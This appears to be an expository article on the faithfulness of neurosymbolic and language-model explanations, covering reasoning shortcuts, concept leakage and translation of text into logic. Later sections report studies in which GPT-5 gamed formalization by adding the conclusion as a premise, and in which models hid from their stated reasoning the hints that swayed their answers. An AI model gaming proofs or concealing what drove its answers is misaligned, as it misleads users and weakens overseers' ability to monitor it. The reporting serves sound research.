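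The driving rule is one of these. With two concepts there are four possible situations: neither a pedestrian nor a red light, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. A mapping sends each true situation to the one the extractor reports. If the car has to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light, the extractor must report "neither" correctly, because no other report leads to "go". It can report each of the other three situations as any of those three, because they all lead to "stop". That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that keep every answer right, but only one of them reports every situation correctly.

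Both counts follow the same formula. Let β(g) be the answer that the rule gives for the true concepts g, and let α be a mapping from true to reported concepts. Then

number of shortcuts = number of mappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, minus 1.

The subtraction removes the correct mapping, which leaves 59 shortcuts for the digits and 26 for driving. The formula counts only mappings that always give the same reading in the same situation. A network can also mix several mappings, for instance by giving two wrong readings a probability of one half each.

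*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. The driving rule treats `pedestrian` and `red_light` identically, so swapping them doesn't change whether the rule is satisfied. The argument that rules alone don't fix reference therefore also applies to trained systems, including those with cameras.

### A valid proof about the wrong thing

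Suppose the extractor has learned one of the 26 shortcuts and turns on `red_light` for red lights and pedestrians alike, while `pedestrian` always stays off. A child steps into the road and the car stops, as it should. The explanation would read:

```
the car stops, because
    there is a red light.
```

The proof gives the correct steps from the concepts onwards, because the concept called `red_light` was on and the rule derived "stop" from it. Traffic law also supports the rule. But the explanation fails on reference, because there is no red light.

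False facts entered into an ordinary logic program often lead to wrong answers that somebody notices. A reasoning shortcut leaves all the answers in the training data correct, so testing the answers on similar data won't reveal it. A passenger looking out of the window could see that a reported red light was actually a person, but an investigator who has only the written explanations couldn't tell.

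If the only aim is to get accurate answers that obey the rule, Marconato and colleagues point out, shortcuts do no harm. They become dangerous when somebody uses the concepts with another rule. In their example, engineers put the same extractor into an autonomous ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency as long as nobody is in the road:

```
go :- emergency, not pedestrian.
```

When a child steps in front of the ambulance, the extractor again outputs a red light and no pedestrian. From this, the new rule derives "go". The proof is as valid as before, and it includes the absence of a pedestrian as a reason for driving on.

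Formal verification can fail in the same way. An engineer might prove that the ambulance never goes when `pedestrian` is on. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't protect pedestrians if that concept doesn't turn on when people are in the road.

### How often systems learn shortcuts

A task can allow many shortcuts without a network learning any of them, so counting the possible shortcuts isn't enough to show how serious the problem is. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, tested whether networks learn shortcuts on two tasks where the training data included every combination of concepts. In one task, systems had to add two handwritten digits. In the other, they received three bits and had to say whether the number of ones was odd. The researchers trained DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss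 and Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. For each method, they collected 30 models that fitted the data almost perfectly, then checked the concepts those models had learned.

All of the models for the three-bit task had learned a shortcut. For addition, so had 96.7% of the models trained with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with the Semantic Loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. These networks processed the whole input at once, so they could, for example, report the two digits in the wrong order. When the researchers made the networks process each digit or bit separately, none of the models learned a shortcut with any method.

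Separate processing was not enough when the data were incomplete. In another test, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Both 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 make 12, for example, so a network can read even digits as odd ones and still get such sums right. The researchers measured performance with F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The Semantic Loss scored 99.3 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits.

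These are artificial tasks, but BDD-OIA consists of frames from real driving videos. According to *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), it has about 16,000 training frames, with labels for 21 concepts and for four actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on it with and without the concept labels, and averaged the F1 scores over the actions and over the concepts:

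| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels, with a term that encourages varied concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action and concept labels, with the same term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels only, then the rule | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Without concept labels, the system was better at choosing actions but much worse at identifying what was in the picture. A developer who picked the version with the highest action score would get one of the two versions that were worst at identifying concepts.

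Shortcuts don't explain all of the missing points. An extractor that learned directly from the concept labels still scored only about 60, and the labels are unreliable. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) shows two BDD-OIA frames with pedestrians, only one of which is labeled "pedestrian", because the people in the other didn't cause the car to stop. An extractor would lose points for correctly detecting those people. Some labels also depend on earlier frames, which the extractor never receives.

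The 21-point gap between training with and without concept labels is therefore better evidence than the low score of 39.4, although part of the gap may come from learning the dataset's labelling habits. More direct evidence comes from Marconato and colleagues, who found that for some actions DeepProbLog reported the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was. Because such an explanation is the same every time, it can't show why the car stopped on a particular occasion.

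BDD-OIA is also unsuitable for systematically testing how shortcuts affect a system in scenes unlike its training data. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) therefore created a synthetic replacement, SDD-OIA, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. Their program chooses an action, picks concepts that lead to it, and renders a 3D traffic scene that shows them, so the labels match the scene by construction. One of their tests on unfamiliar scenes involves an autonomous ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency.

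The concepts can be hard to learn even with good labels. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports fine-tuning a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text, on the concept labels of SDD-OIA. The model's concept accuracy rose from 0% to 37.33% on new scenes similar to those in training, and to 31.92% on unfamiliar kinds of scenes. The measure seems strict, given the starting score of exactly zero, and may require every concept in an image to be right. Even so, the model's explanations would often contain false statements about the scene.

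### Labels, extra tasks and reconstruction

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the answers. But in the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and get the rest wrong. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations (2²¹), although traffic rules and common sense exclude many of them. Large pre-trained models could produce the labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models make mistakes even with basic concepts.

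Andolfi and Giunchiglia propose labelling only a small set of typical examples for each concept, which takes less work. The network converts each example to a vector, and the average of these vectors becomes the concept's prototype. The network then assigns a new image to the concept with the closest prototype. This works if images of the same concept form distinct clusters, which they may not for a concept as abstract as "the road is clear".

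People can also add constraints to the rule. With a constraint that a traffic light can't be red and green at once, a network can no longer label a pedestrian as a red light when the same picture contains a green light. Such additions require someone who knows both the subject and the rule, and they aren't always possible. For example, adding a constraint to the rule of addition would turn it into a different rule.

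Another option is to train the same extractor on several tasks, so that a wrong reading has to satisfy all of their rules. How many wrong readings this rules out depends heavily on the tasks. If the system must also determine whether the first digit in each of the two sums above is greater than the second, five of the ten readings of 4 and 5 remain, and three of the six readings of 3 and 2, which leaves 15 of the original 60 combinations. If it must give the product instead, only four remain, because the network can still swap the digits within either pair without changing their sum or product. Marconato and colleagues state that only the intended reading remains, which overlooks these swaps.

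Reconstruction needs no extra labels. A second network redraws the image from the reported concepts and details such as handwriting style, and training penalises it for a poor copy. If the extractor reports both 2 and 5 as "4", the reported concept doesn't determine which digit to draw. The penalty therefore discourages readings that merge different digits, but not readings that exchange them. Of the 60 readings, 36 give each of the four digits a different value, so the penalty would not rule them out. For driving, six of the 27 mappings keep all four situations distinct. Streets are also much harder to redraw than digits, and Marconato and colleagues consider the method impractical for images like those in BDD-OIA.

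Marconato and colleagues tried several of these remedies on digit tasks in 2023. The scores below are F1 for the digits, not for the sums:

| Task and remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs, no remedy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 16 pairs, reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 16 pairs, some concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| 16 pairs, some concept labels and varied concepts | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
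| 16 pairs, all of these | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |
| Separate task, addition only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Separate task, multiplication only | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Separate task, both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

Training on addition and multiplication together worked for all three methods. The other remedies usually did little or nothing by themselves, and combining them helped some methods far more than others. A developer can't know in advance which combination will work, and needs some concept labels to find out.

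The results for real driving are less encouraging. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists ten remedies and shows whether each had prevented every shortcut on particular tasks. Four of them, including concept labels and prototypes, had failed to do so on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes, and nobody had evaluated the other six on it.

Some supporters of neuro-symbolic systems expect users to correct wrong concepts. In *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, users question a network in a logical language and then add constraints for further training. The paper acknowledges the problem of reasoning shortcuts, which its proposal "is expected to mitigate". But a user who reads only the logical answers can't tell that `red_light` stands for pedestrians. To find out, they would have to compare the answers with the pictures, which amounts to labelling concepts by hand.

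### Systems that signal doubt

If a shortcut can't be removed, a system might at least warn people about it. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* trains several concept extractors on the same task, rewards them for predicting different concepts while still getting the answers right, and averages their predictions. For driving, one extractor might label every pedestrian as a red light, and another might label every red light as a pedestrian. Their average would not favor either concept. All the extractors would still make the same prediction for green lights, because in this example only a green light and an otherwise clear road lead to "go".

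The explanation for stopping could then be that there was a pedestrian or a red light, and that the system can't determine which. This is less informative than the earlier explanation, but true. An engineer who read it would also know not to use these concepts in an ambulance.

A single extractor that treats the concepts as independent has difficulty representing this kind of uncertainty. If it gives `pedestrian` and `red_light` a probability of 0.5 each, it also gives "neither" a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a car that certainly has to stop gets a 25% probability of "go". Training on actions penalises this, which pushes the extractor towards confidence in one of the two concepts, even if it is the wrong one. Averaging several confident extractors avoids the problem because each one assigns a high probability to at least one reason to stop.

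Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten extractors are enough in practice, though each is a separate network that has to be trained. Labeling only the concepts on which the extractors disagree most reduces the number of labels needed to remove the shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the extractors could have learned the same shortcut.

### When shortcuts provably disappear

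In some tasks, correct answers guarantee correct concepts. The simplest condition for this is that each answer follows from only one assignment of concepts. If two yes-or-no concepts count as 1 or 0 and the rule is y = 2c₁ + c₂, the four assignments give the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the answer determines the concepts. The driving rule does not meet this condition, because three assignments lead to "stop". BDD-OIA cannot meet it, because its four yes-or-no actions allow at most 16 different answers and there are far more combinations of concepts.

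Marconato and colleagues describe a 2023 result showing that a weaker condition is enough if the network processes each part of the input separately and in the same way. Inputs made of one repeated concept must never give the same answer as inputs made of another. Addition meets this condition, because 4 + 4 = 8 and no other digit added to itself makes 8. If the training data include such sums, a network that gets them right must read the 4 correctly. Checking whether two bits differ doesn't meet the condition, because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1, so a network could swap all zeros and ones and still get every answer right.

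This result also covers networks that make some mistakes. For k inputs, the error rate on concepts is at most proportional to the k-th root of the error rate on answers, as the answer error rate approaches zero. With two digits, reducing the error rate on sums by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on the digit error rate by only a factor of 10.

Separate processing would even solve the small driving example. If `pedestrian` could depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and `red_light` only on whether there is a red light, only the correct one of the 27 mappings would remain. But to give the network the right part of the picture for each concept, another program would first have to find the people and the traffic lights, and that program would already have done most of the grounding.

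More generally, if the count of shortcuts is zero, any system that fits the answers perfectly has the right concepts, as long as it can't be fully confident in an answer while it is undecided between concepts that lead to different answers. This is roughly the condition the proof requires, and DeepProbLog meets it. The proof also assumes that the rule is correct, that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. It applies to perfect performance on the whole distribution of data, which no real driving system achieves.

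Developers can check a task for shortcuts before training a model. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts, and a procedure in answer set programming that checks whether the constraints allow only the intended mapping. Explicit logical rules are an advantage here because a program can compute which confusions they permit. But someone has to specify which combinations of concepts occur in the training data, which people seldom know for real images.

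### Concepts that carry extra information

In a concept bottleneck model, the final rule is learned as well. One network predicts named concepts, and a second part, usually a weighted sum, turns them into an answer. People often train that network on concept labels, which makes the names less likely to stand for the wrong things. But the second part typically receives numbers between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and those numbers can contain information beyond the named concepts, which researchers call concept leakage.

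Suppose such a model gives `pedestrian` a value of 0.9 for a person on a dry road and 0.8 for a person on a wet one. Both values count as "yes", so a test would score the concept as correct in both cases. But the second part of the model could use the difference to brake earlier on wet roads. An explanation that mentions only the pedestrian would then leave out the road's effect on the decision. Here the concept represents both the pedestrian and the state of the road, unlike in a reasoning shortcut, where it represents the wrong thing.

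Some models base their answers partly on concepts that have no labels or names. One such system, which Marconato and colleagues compared with DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, uses them alongside 21 named concepts. It scored 70.8 on actions and 62.1 on concepts, the best concept score in the comparison. Yet an explanation that uses only the named concepts is incomplete whenever the unnamed ones affect the answer. A high concept score shows that the named concepts match their labels, but it doesn't show that the answer depends only on them.

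Learning the rule also creates a new kind of shortcut. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a model has to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd, but the training data never pair an even first digit with an odd second one. If odd counts as 1 and even as 0, the model could learn to subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every pair in the training data but −1 for the missing pairs. The model can learn the concepts correctly and still learn the wrong rule, so labelling the concepts isn't enough to prevent this shortcut.

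One way to reduce leakage is to round each concept's value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part, as NeSyFOLD does with its filters. This removes the difference between 0.8 and 0.9, but it also removes real uncertainty, such as a value of 0.5 for a shape in the fog that may or may not be a person.

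## Language models that translate questions into logic

When the input is text instead of a picture, a widely proposed design uses a language model to translate the question and the relevant information into predicates. A logical reasoner derives an answer from them, and the language model translates the answer back into English. Tudor and colleagues recommend this design for s(CASP), with the language model handling the conversation and the reasoner doing all the reasoning.

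Two systems from 2023 helped establish the pattern. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each question as a short program, which an ordinary interpreter then ran to get the answer. In *Logic-LM*, Pan and colleagues passed a model's translation to a logical solver. If the solver reported an error, they sent the message back to the model to revise the translation. Both papers describe the resulting reasoning as faithful, which is accurate for the steps after translation.

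### A restaurant adviser

In *Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming*, Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built a restaurant adviser from GPT-3 and s(CASP). A user might ask it for a place that serves curry and isn't expensive.

1. GPT-3, whose prompt contains about a dozen example sentences with their predicates, translates the request into `restaurant-name(query)`, `prefer(curry)` and `priceRange([cheap, moderate])`. The word `query` marks what the user wants to know.
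2. The program adds these predicates to its record of the conversation. A hand-written rule links curry to Indian and Thai food, so the program also adds `cuisine([indian, thai])`.
3. Other rules in s(CASP) work out what is still missing, such as a customer rating. GPT-3 turns the missing predicate into a question for the user.
4. GPT-3 translates the user's reply in the same way, and the cycle repeats until nothing is missing.
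5. s(CASP) searches a database for a restaurant that fits, and GPT-3 puts the result into English.

The researchers also tried GPT-3 by itself, with the database in its prompt. When a user asked for somewhere more expensive, it recommended a restaurant called The Wrestlers and said it was moderately priced, although the database lists it as cheap. In the combined system, s(CASP) can only retrieve the price in the database, but GPT-3 still writes the final sentence, so the user could still see the wrong price.

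A sample conversation shows how hard it can be to locate the source of a mistake. The user can't find a cheap restaurant and agrees to a high price, provided the quality is "at least above average". The adviser recommends The Rice Boat, then says its customer rating is average. Rajasekharan and colleagues don't print the predicates for this request. GPT-3 may have mistranslated "at least above average", or a rule may have relaxed the requirement. An engineer with access to the predicates could find out, which is an advantage over using GPT-3 alone.

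GPT-3 produced the right predicates and values with 89.33% accuracy on 500 test sentences. If this is the share of sentences it translated perfectly, and its errors are independent, it would translate every sentence correctly in only about 57% of five-sentence conversations (0.8933⁵ ≈ 0.57).

The same paper contains a proof with a false statement. In an arithmetic problem, Joan finds 70 seashells, gives some to Sam and has 27 left. The translation includes `has(joan, 27, 2, k)`, which correctly assigns the remaining shells to Joan, but the proof that she gave away 43 contains `has(sam, 27, 2, k)`, which assigns them to Sam. This may only be a misprint. If the system did produce it, the system reached the right answer with a false explanation, since the number of shells Joan gave away doesn't follow from Sam having 27.

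Using a reasoner improved accuracy mainly for the weaker model. On questions about physical properties, such as whether a toy car rolls further on wood or carpet, a small version of GPT-3 scored 63.5% by itself and 85.2% with the reasoner s(CASP). The large version scored 90.5% with or without it. The predicates also helped the researchers find the causes of some errors. For example, the model had sometimes used a property that the rules didn't cover, such as "smoke" where they needed "heat".

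### A valid proof from the wrong rule

Suppose a club has the rule "Members may enter unless suspended", and Ana is a suspended member. A correct translation would be:

```
member(ana).
suspended(ana).
may_enter(X) :- member(X), not suspended(X).
```

The query `?- may_enter(ana)` fails, as it should. Now suppose the language model leaves out the exception and writes this rule instead:

```
may_enter(X) :- member(X).
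```

The query succeeds, and the explanation reads:

```
ana may enter, because
    ana is a member.
```

The proof is valid, but Ana is not allowed in. The program still contains the fact that she is suspended, but no rule connects it to the query, so it doesn't appear in the proof. The error here is in the rule, whereas in a reasoning shortcut it is in the facts.

This mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. If 2% of members are suspended, the program gives the right answer for the other 98%. The correct program's explanation for admitting them would include one more line, that there is no evidence of a suspension. A doorman who knows the club's rules might notice that this line is missing, but someone who relies on the system to learn the rules would not.

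The proof covers only the middle step of the process:

| Step | What carries it out | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| From English to facts and rules | Language model | No |
| From facts and rules to the answer | Logical reasoner | Yes |
| From the proof to English | Language model or fixed phrases | No |

The last step, translating logic into English, is easier to make reliable than the first, translating the user's question into logic. The fixed phrases of s(CASP) always express a predicate in the same words, whereas GPT-3 describes The Rice Boat first as having mixed customer feedback and later as having an average rating, presumably from the same database entry. No comparable set of fixed phrases can handle everything a user might type, so developers can't easily replace the language model in the first step.

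### How often translations preserve meaning

To measure accuracy, researchers need a definition of a correct translation. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) defines a full translation as a formula, a description of what each symbol means, and possibly some background rules. The description is needed because a symbol's name doesn't fix its meaning. The formula is correct if, given those meanings and rules, it is true exactly when the original sentence is.

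A sentence can also have several correct translations with different vocabularies. A translation of "Every student passed some exam" could use a relation between students and exams, or a single predicate `PassedSomeExam`. The single predicate leaves no way to represent later which exam a student passed.

Many tests avoid this problem by giving the model the vocabulary. A solver then checks whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) tested four models this way in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* OpenAI's o3-mini was right on 94% of 159 textbook exercises and 80% of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO, a collection of short stories with logical translations written by experts. The textbook's carefully checked answers most likely helped its score on the exercises. The other three models scored 84% to 85% on the exercises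 and 72% to 74% on FOLIO.

Some of the apparent errors were in the reference formulas. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers with training in logic checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, a dataset that GPT-4 generated. They judged 42.5% of the FOLIO formulas and 42% of the MALLS formulas incorrect. They then corrected the formulas and tested three models against both versions:

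| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |

The models also received a corrected vocabulary in the second test, which may account for part of the improvement. Even so, the best model failed to match about a quarter of the corrected FOLIO formulas.

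The audit also found mistakes made by people. Experts wrote the faulty FOLIO formulas, so a logic program written by hand may not match its author's intentions either. The guidelines for the people who checked MALLS also contained mistakes. They allowed "A turtle has a shell and can swim" to be translated as a formula stating that there is something which, if it is a turtle, has a shell and can swim. That formula is true as long as anything exists that isn't a turtle, such as a teacup.

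Some sentences have more than one defensible translation, even with a fixed vocabulary. The reviewers found such alternatives for 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries. On unambiguous entries alone, Gemma 4 scored 82.7% on FOLIO and 93.9% on MALLS. The club's rule is also ambiguous because it doesn't say whether non-members may enter. The logic program refuses them all, which would be wrong if the club admits guests.

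Supplying the vocabulary works for the restaurant adviser, which has a fixed list of predicates. A system that answers open-ended questions has to choose its own predicates, and in their survey, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues found no work that directly measures how well models do this.

### Translations that make the proof easier

A model that writes its own translation could also make a difficult proof easy by changing the premises. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this on 303 problems, in which the models had to decide whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The models chose their own predicates and wrote both the translation and the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

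Kim and colleagues found no systematic sign of this behaviour when the models wrote everything in one go. They told the models which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, but the models mostly reported failure when the specified answer was wrong.

The results changed when the researchers finalized the translation before asking for the proof in a separate step. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, it had stated the conclusion as a premise. A fixed reasoner such as s(CASP) would prevent this, because it can only use the program it receives.

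DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises at the proof stage, but it sometimes mistranslated premises before that stage, an error that a fixed reasoner can't prevent. In one of its single-step answers, "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores. Kim and colleagues used another language model to look for unfaithful translations, and it missed this one, so their finding that such cases are rare applies only to those they could detect.

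Legal texts cause similar difficulties. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), language models translated parts of US tax law into Prolog. The code was a usable starting point, but it contained many errors and depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Know Your Limits* (2026) lists inconsistent predicates, invented axioms and missing constraints among the errors in legal translations. The club's missing exception is an example of a missing constraint.

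### Ways to check a translation

The simplest automatic checks test whether the program is well formed and whether the proof succeeds. The faulty club rule passes both. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports that when models translate mathematical statements, such checks are weaker than comparing consequences. To compare consequences in the club example, someone could ask whether a suspended member may enter. The faulty program would return yes, which contradicts the original sentence.

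Another method is to translate the logic back into English and then into logic again. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied it to 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules. They supplied the vocabulary, and a solver checked whether the first and last formulas were equivalent:

| Model | Traffic rules that matched | Wildlife rules that matched |
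|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 67.1% |

These figures measure agreement between two translations, so they don't show how many translations were correct. The faulty club rule would probably pass, because a model would translate it into English as "Members may enter" and then back into the same faulty rule. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a condition missing from both versions.

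A mismatch doesn't prove that the original translation was wrong either, since the error could come from a later step. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's translations without knowing the solver's verdict, and judged 13 of the 14 matching translations and 8 of the 11 mismatched ones faithful. The other four each had one detail wrong, such as a limit or a qualifier. This is a small sample with a single judge, but it suggests that the original translations were considerably better than the table implies.

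The researchers also had a language model find the step that caused each mismatch and repair it, with up to three attempts per rule. For Claude, this raised agreement to about 85% on both sets of rules. Exceptions were a recurring problem among the rules that no method could repair. The model that translated the logic back into English restated an exception as a positive rule, and the next translation reversed its meaning.

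Comparing the back-translation with the original sentence is a better way to find missing information. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes a translation that leaves out the object of an action, a building. When fixed rules turn the logic back into English, the building is missing. Likewise, comparing "Members may enter" with the club's rule shows that the exception is gone. An automatic similarity measure might not penalise the difference much, because the two sentences share most of their words.

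People can also check a translation without reading any logic. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), language models produced nine translations of each of ten provisions of EU law. A solver found cases where two translations of the same provision gave different results, and a language model described these cases in English. If one translation of the club's rule included the exception and another didn't, the solver would find the case of a suspended member, and someone from the club could say what should happen.

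Some of the disagreements in that study matched real controversies among legal commentators, so a disagreement doesn't always mean a model made a mistake. The method also misses an exception if every translation leaves it out.

Language models can at least help people decide which formulas to check. In the audit of FOLIO and MALLS, Brunello and colleagues had models flag suspicious formulas and propose corrections. Simulations suggested that people could bring a dataset to 90% accuracy by checking fewer than 20% of its entries, compared with more than 76% without this guidance. On FOLIO, Gemma wrongly flagged only about 3% of the correct formulas. But at 90% accuracy, one formula in ten is still wrong, which may be too many for a system that decides people's legal rights.

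### Asking the model to explain itself

A simpler alternative is to have the language model answer the question and explain its reasons. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models mention what influenced their answers. In one experiment, the prompt contained solved multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the correct answer was always "(A)". In another, the prompt suggested a wrong answer. Such changes reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

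Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

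These experiments show that a model's explanation can leave out something that determined its answer. They don't show how often this happens without planted hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026, argues that such tests stop being informative as models improve and the hints no longer mislead them.

That paper's own test, in which other models predict a model's answers with and without its explanations, covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions from seven datasets. In one dataset, for example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease, and five others predicted its answer for a patient who differed in at most two features. The researchers measured the benefit as

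normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, they make 14 errors per hundred predictions instead of 20, a normalised gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped the predictors more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider can't work out from its answer alone.

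However, about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car had to either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Developers can't assume that explanations will become more reliable with each new model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning it was harder to tell from the reasoning what the model was doing.

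### What each route explains

A proof gives the steps from the translated facts and rules to the answer, but it doesn't explain how the language model arrived at the translation. If an engineer asked the model why it translated "at least above average" as it did, the reply would be another self-explanation. A self-explanation can describe the whole path from the question to the answer, but no part of it is guaranteed to be accurate.

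Neither route solves the problem of reference. In the restaurant adviser, GPT-3 connects the user's word "pricey" to the predicate `priceRange`, and people entered the prices in the database. If language models have some grounded meaning, it may help them choose the right predicate, but s(CASP) still treats that predicate as a symbol. Users are best protected if they can read the translation in plain English, and correct it if necessary, before the reasoner uses it.

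A proof is more useful than a model's self-explanation for judging whether an answer is justified, because a proof must state every premise it uses. When GPT-5 added the conclusion to its premises, anyone could spot the addition by comparing them with the original problem. If each translated rule cites the sentence it came from, a reader can also check whether that sentence supports the rule. A self-explanation may give equally good reasons, but the model may not have used them to reach its answer.

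Suppose the doorman asks why Ana may enter. With the translated program, he can compare the rule `may_enter(X) :- member(X)` with the club's rule book and see that the exception for suspended members is missing. If a language model without a reasoner replies that Ana may enter because she is a member, he can't tell whether it overlooked the exception or wrongly concluded that she wasn't suspended.
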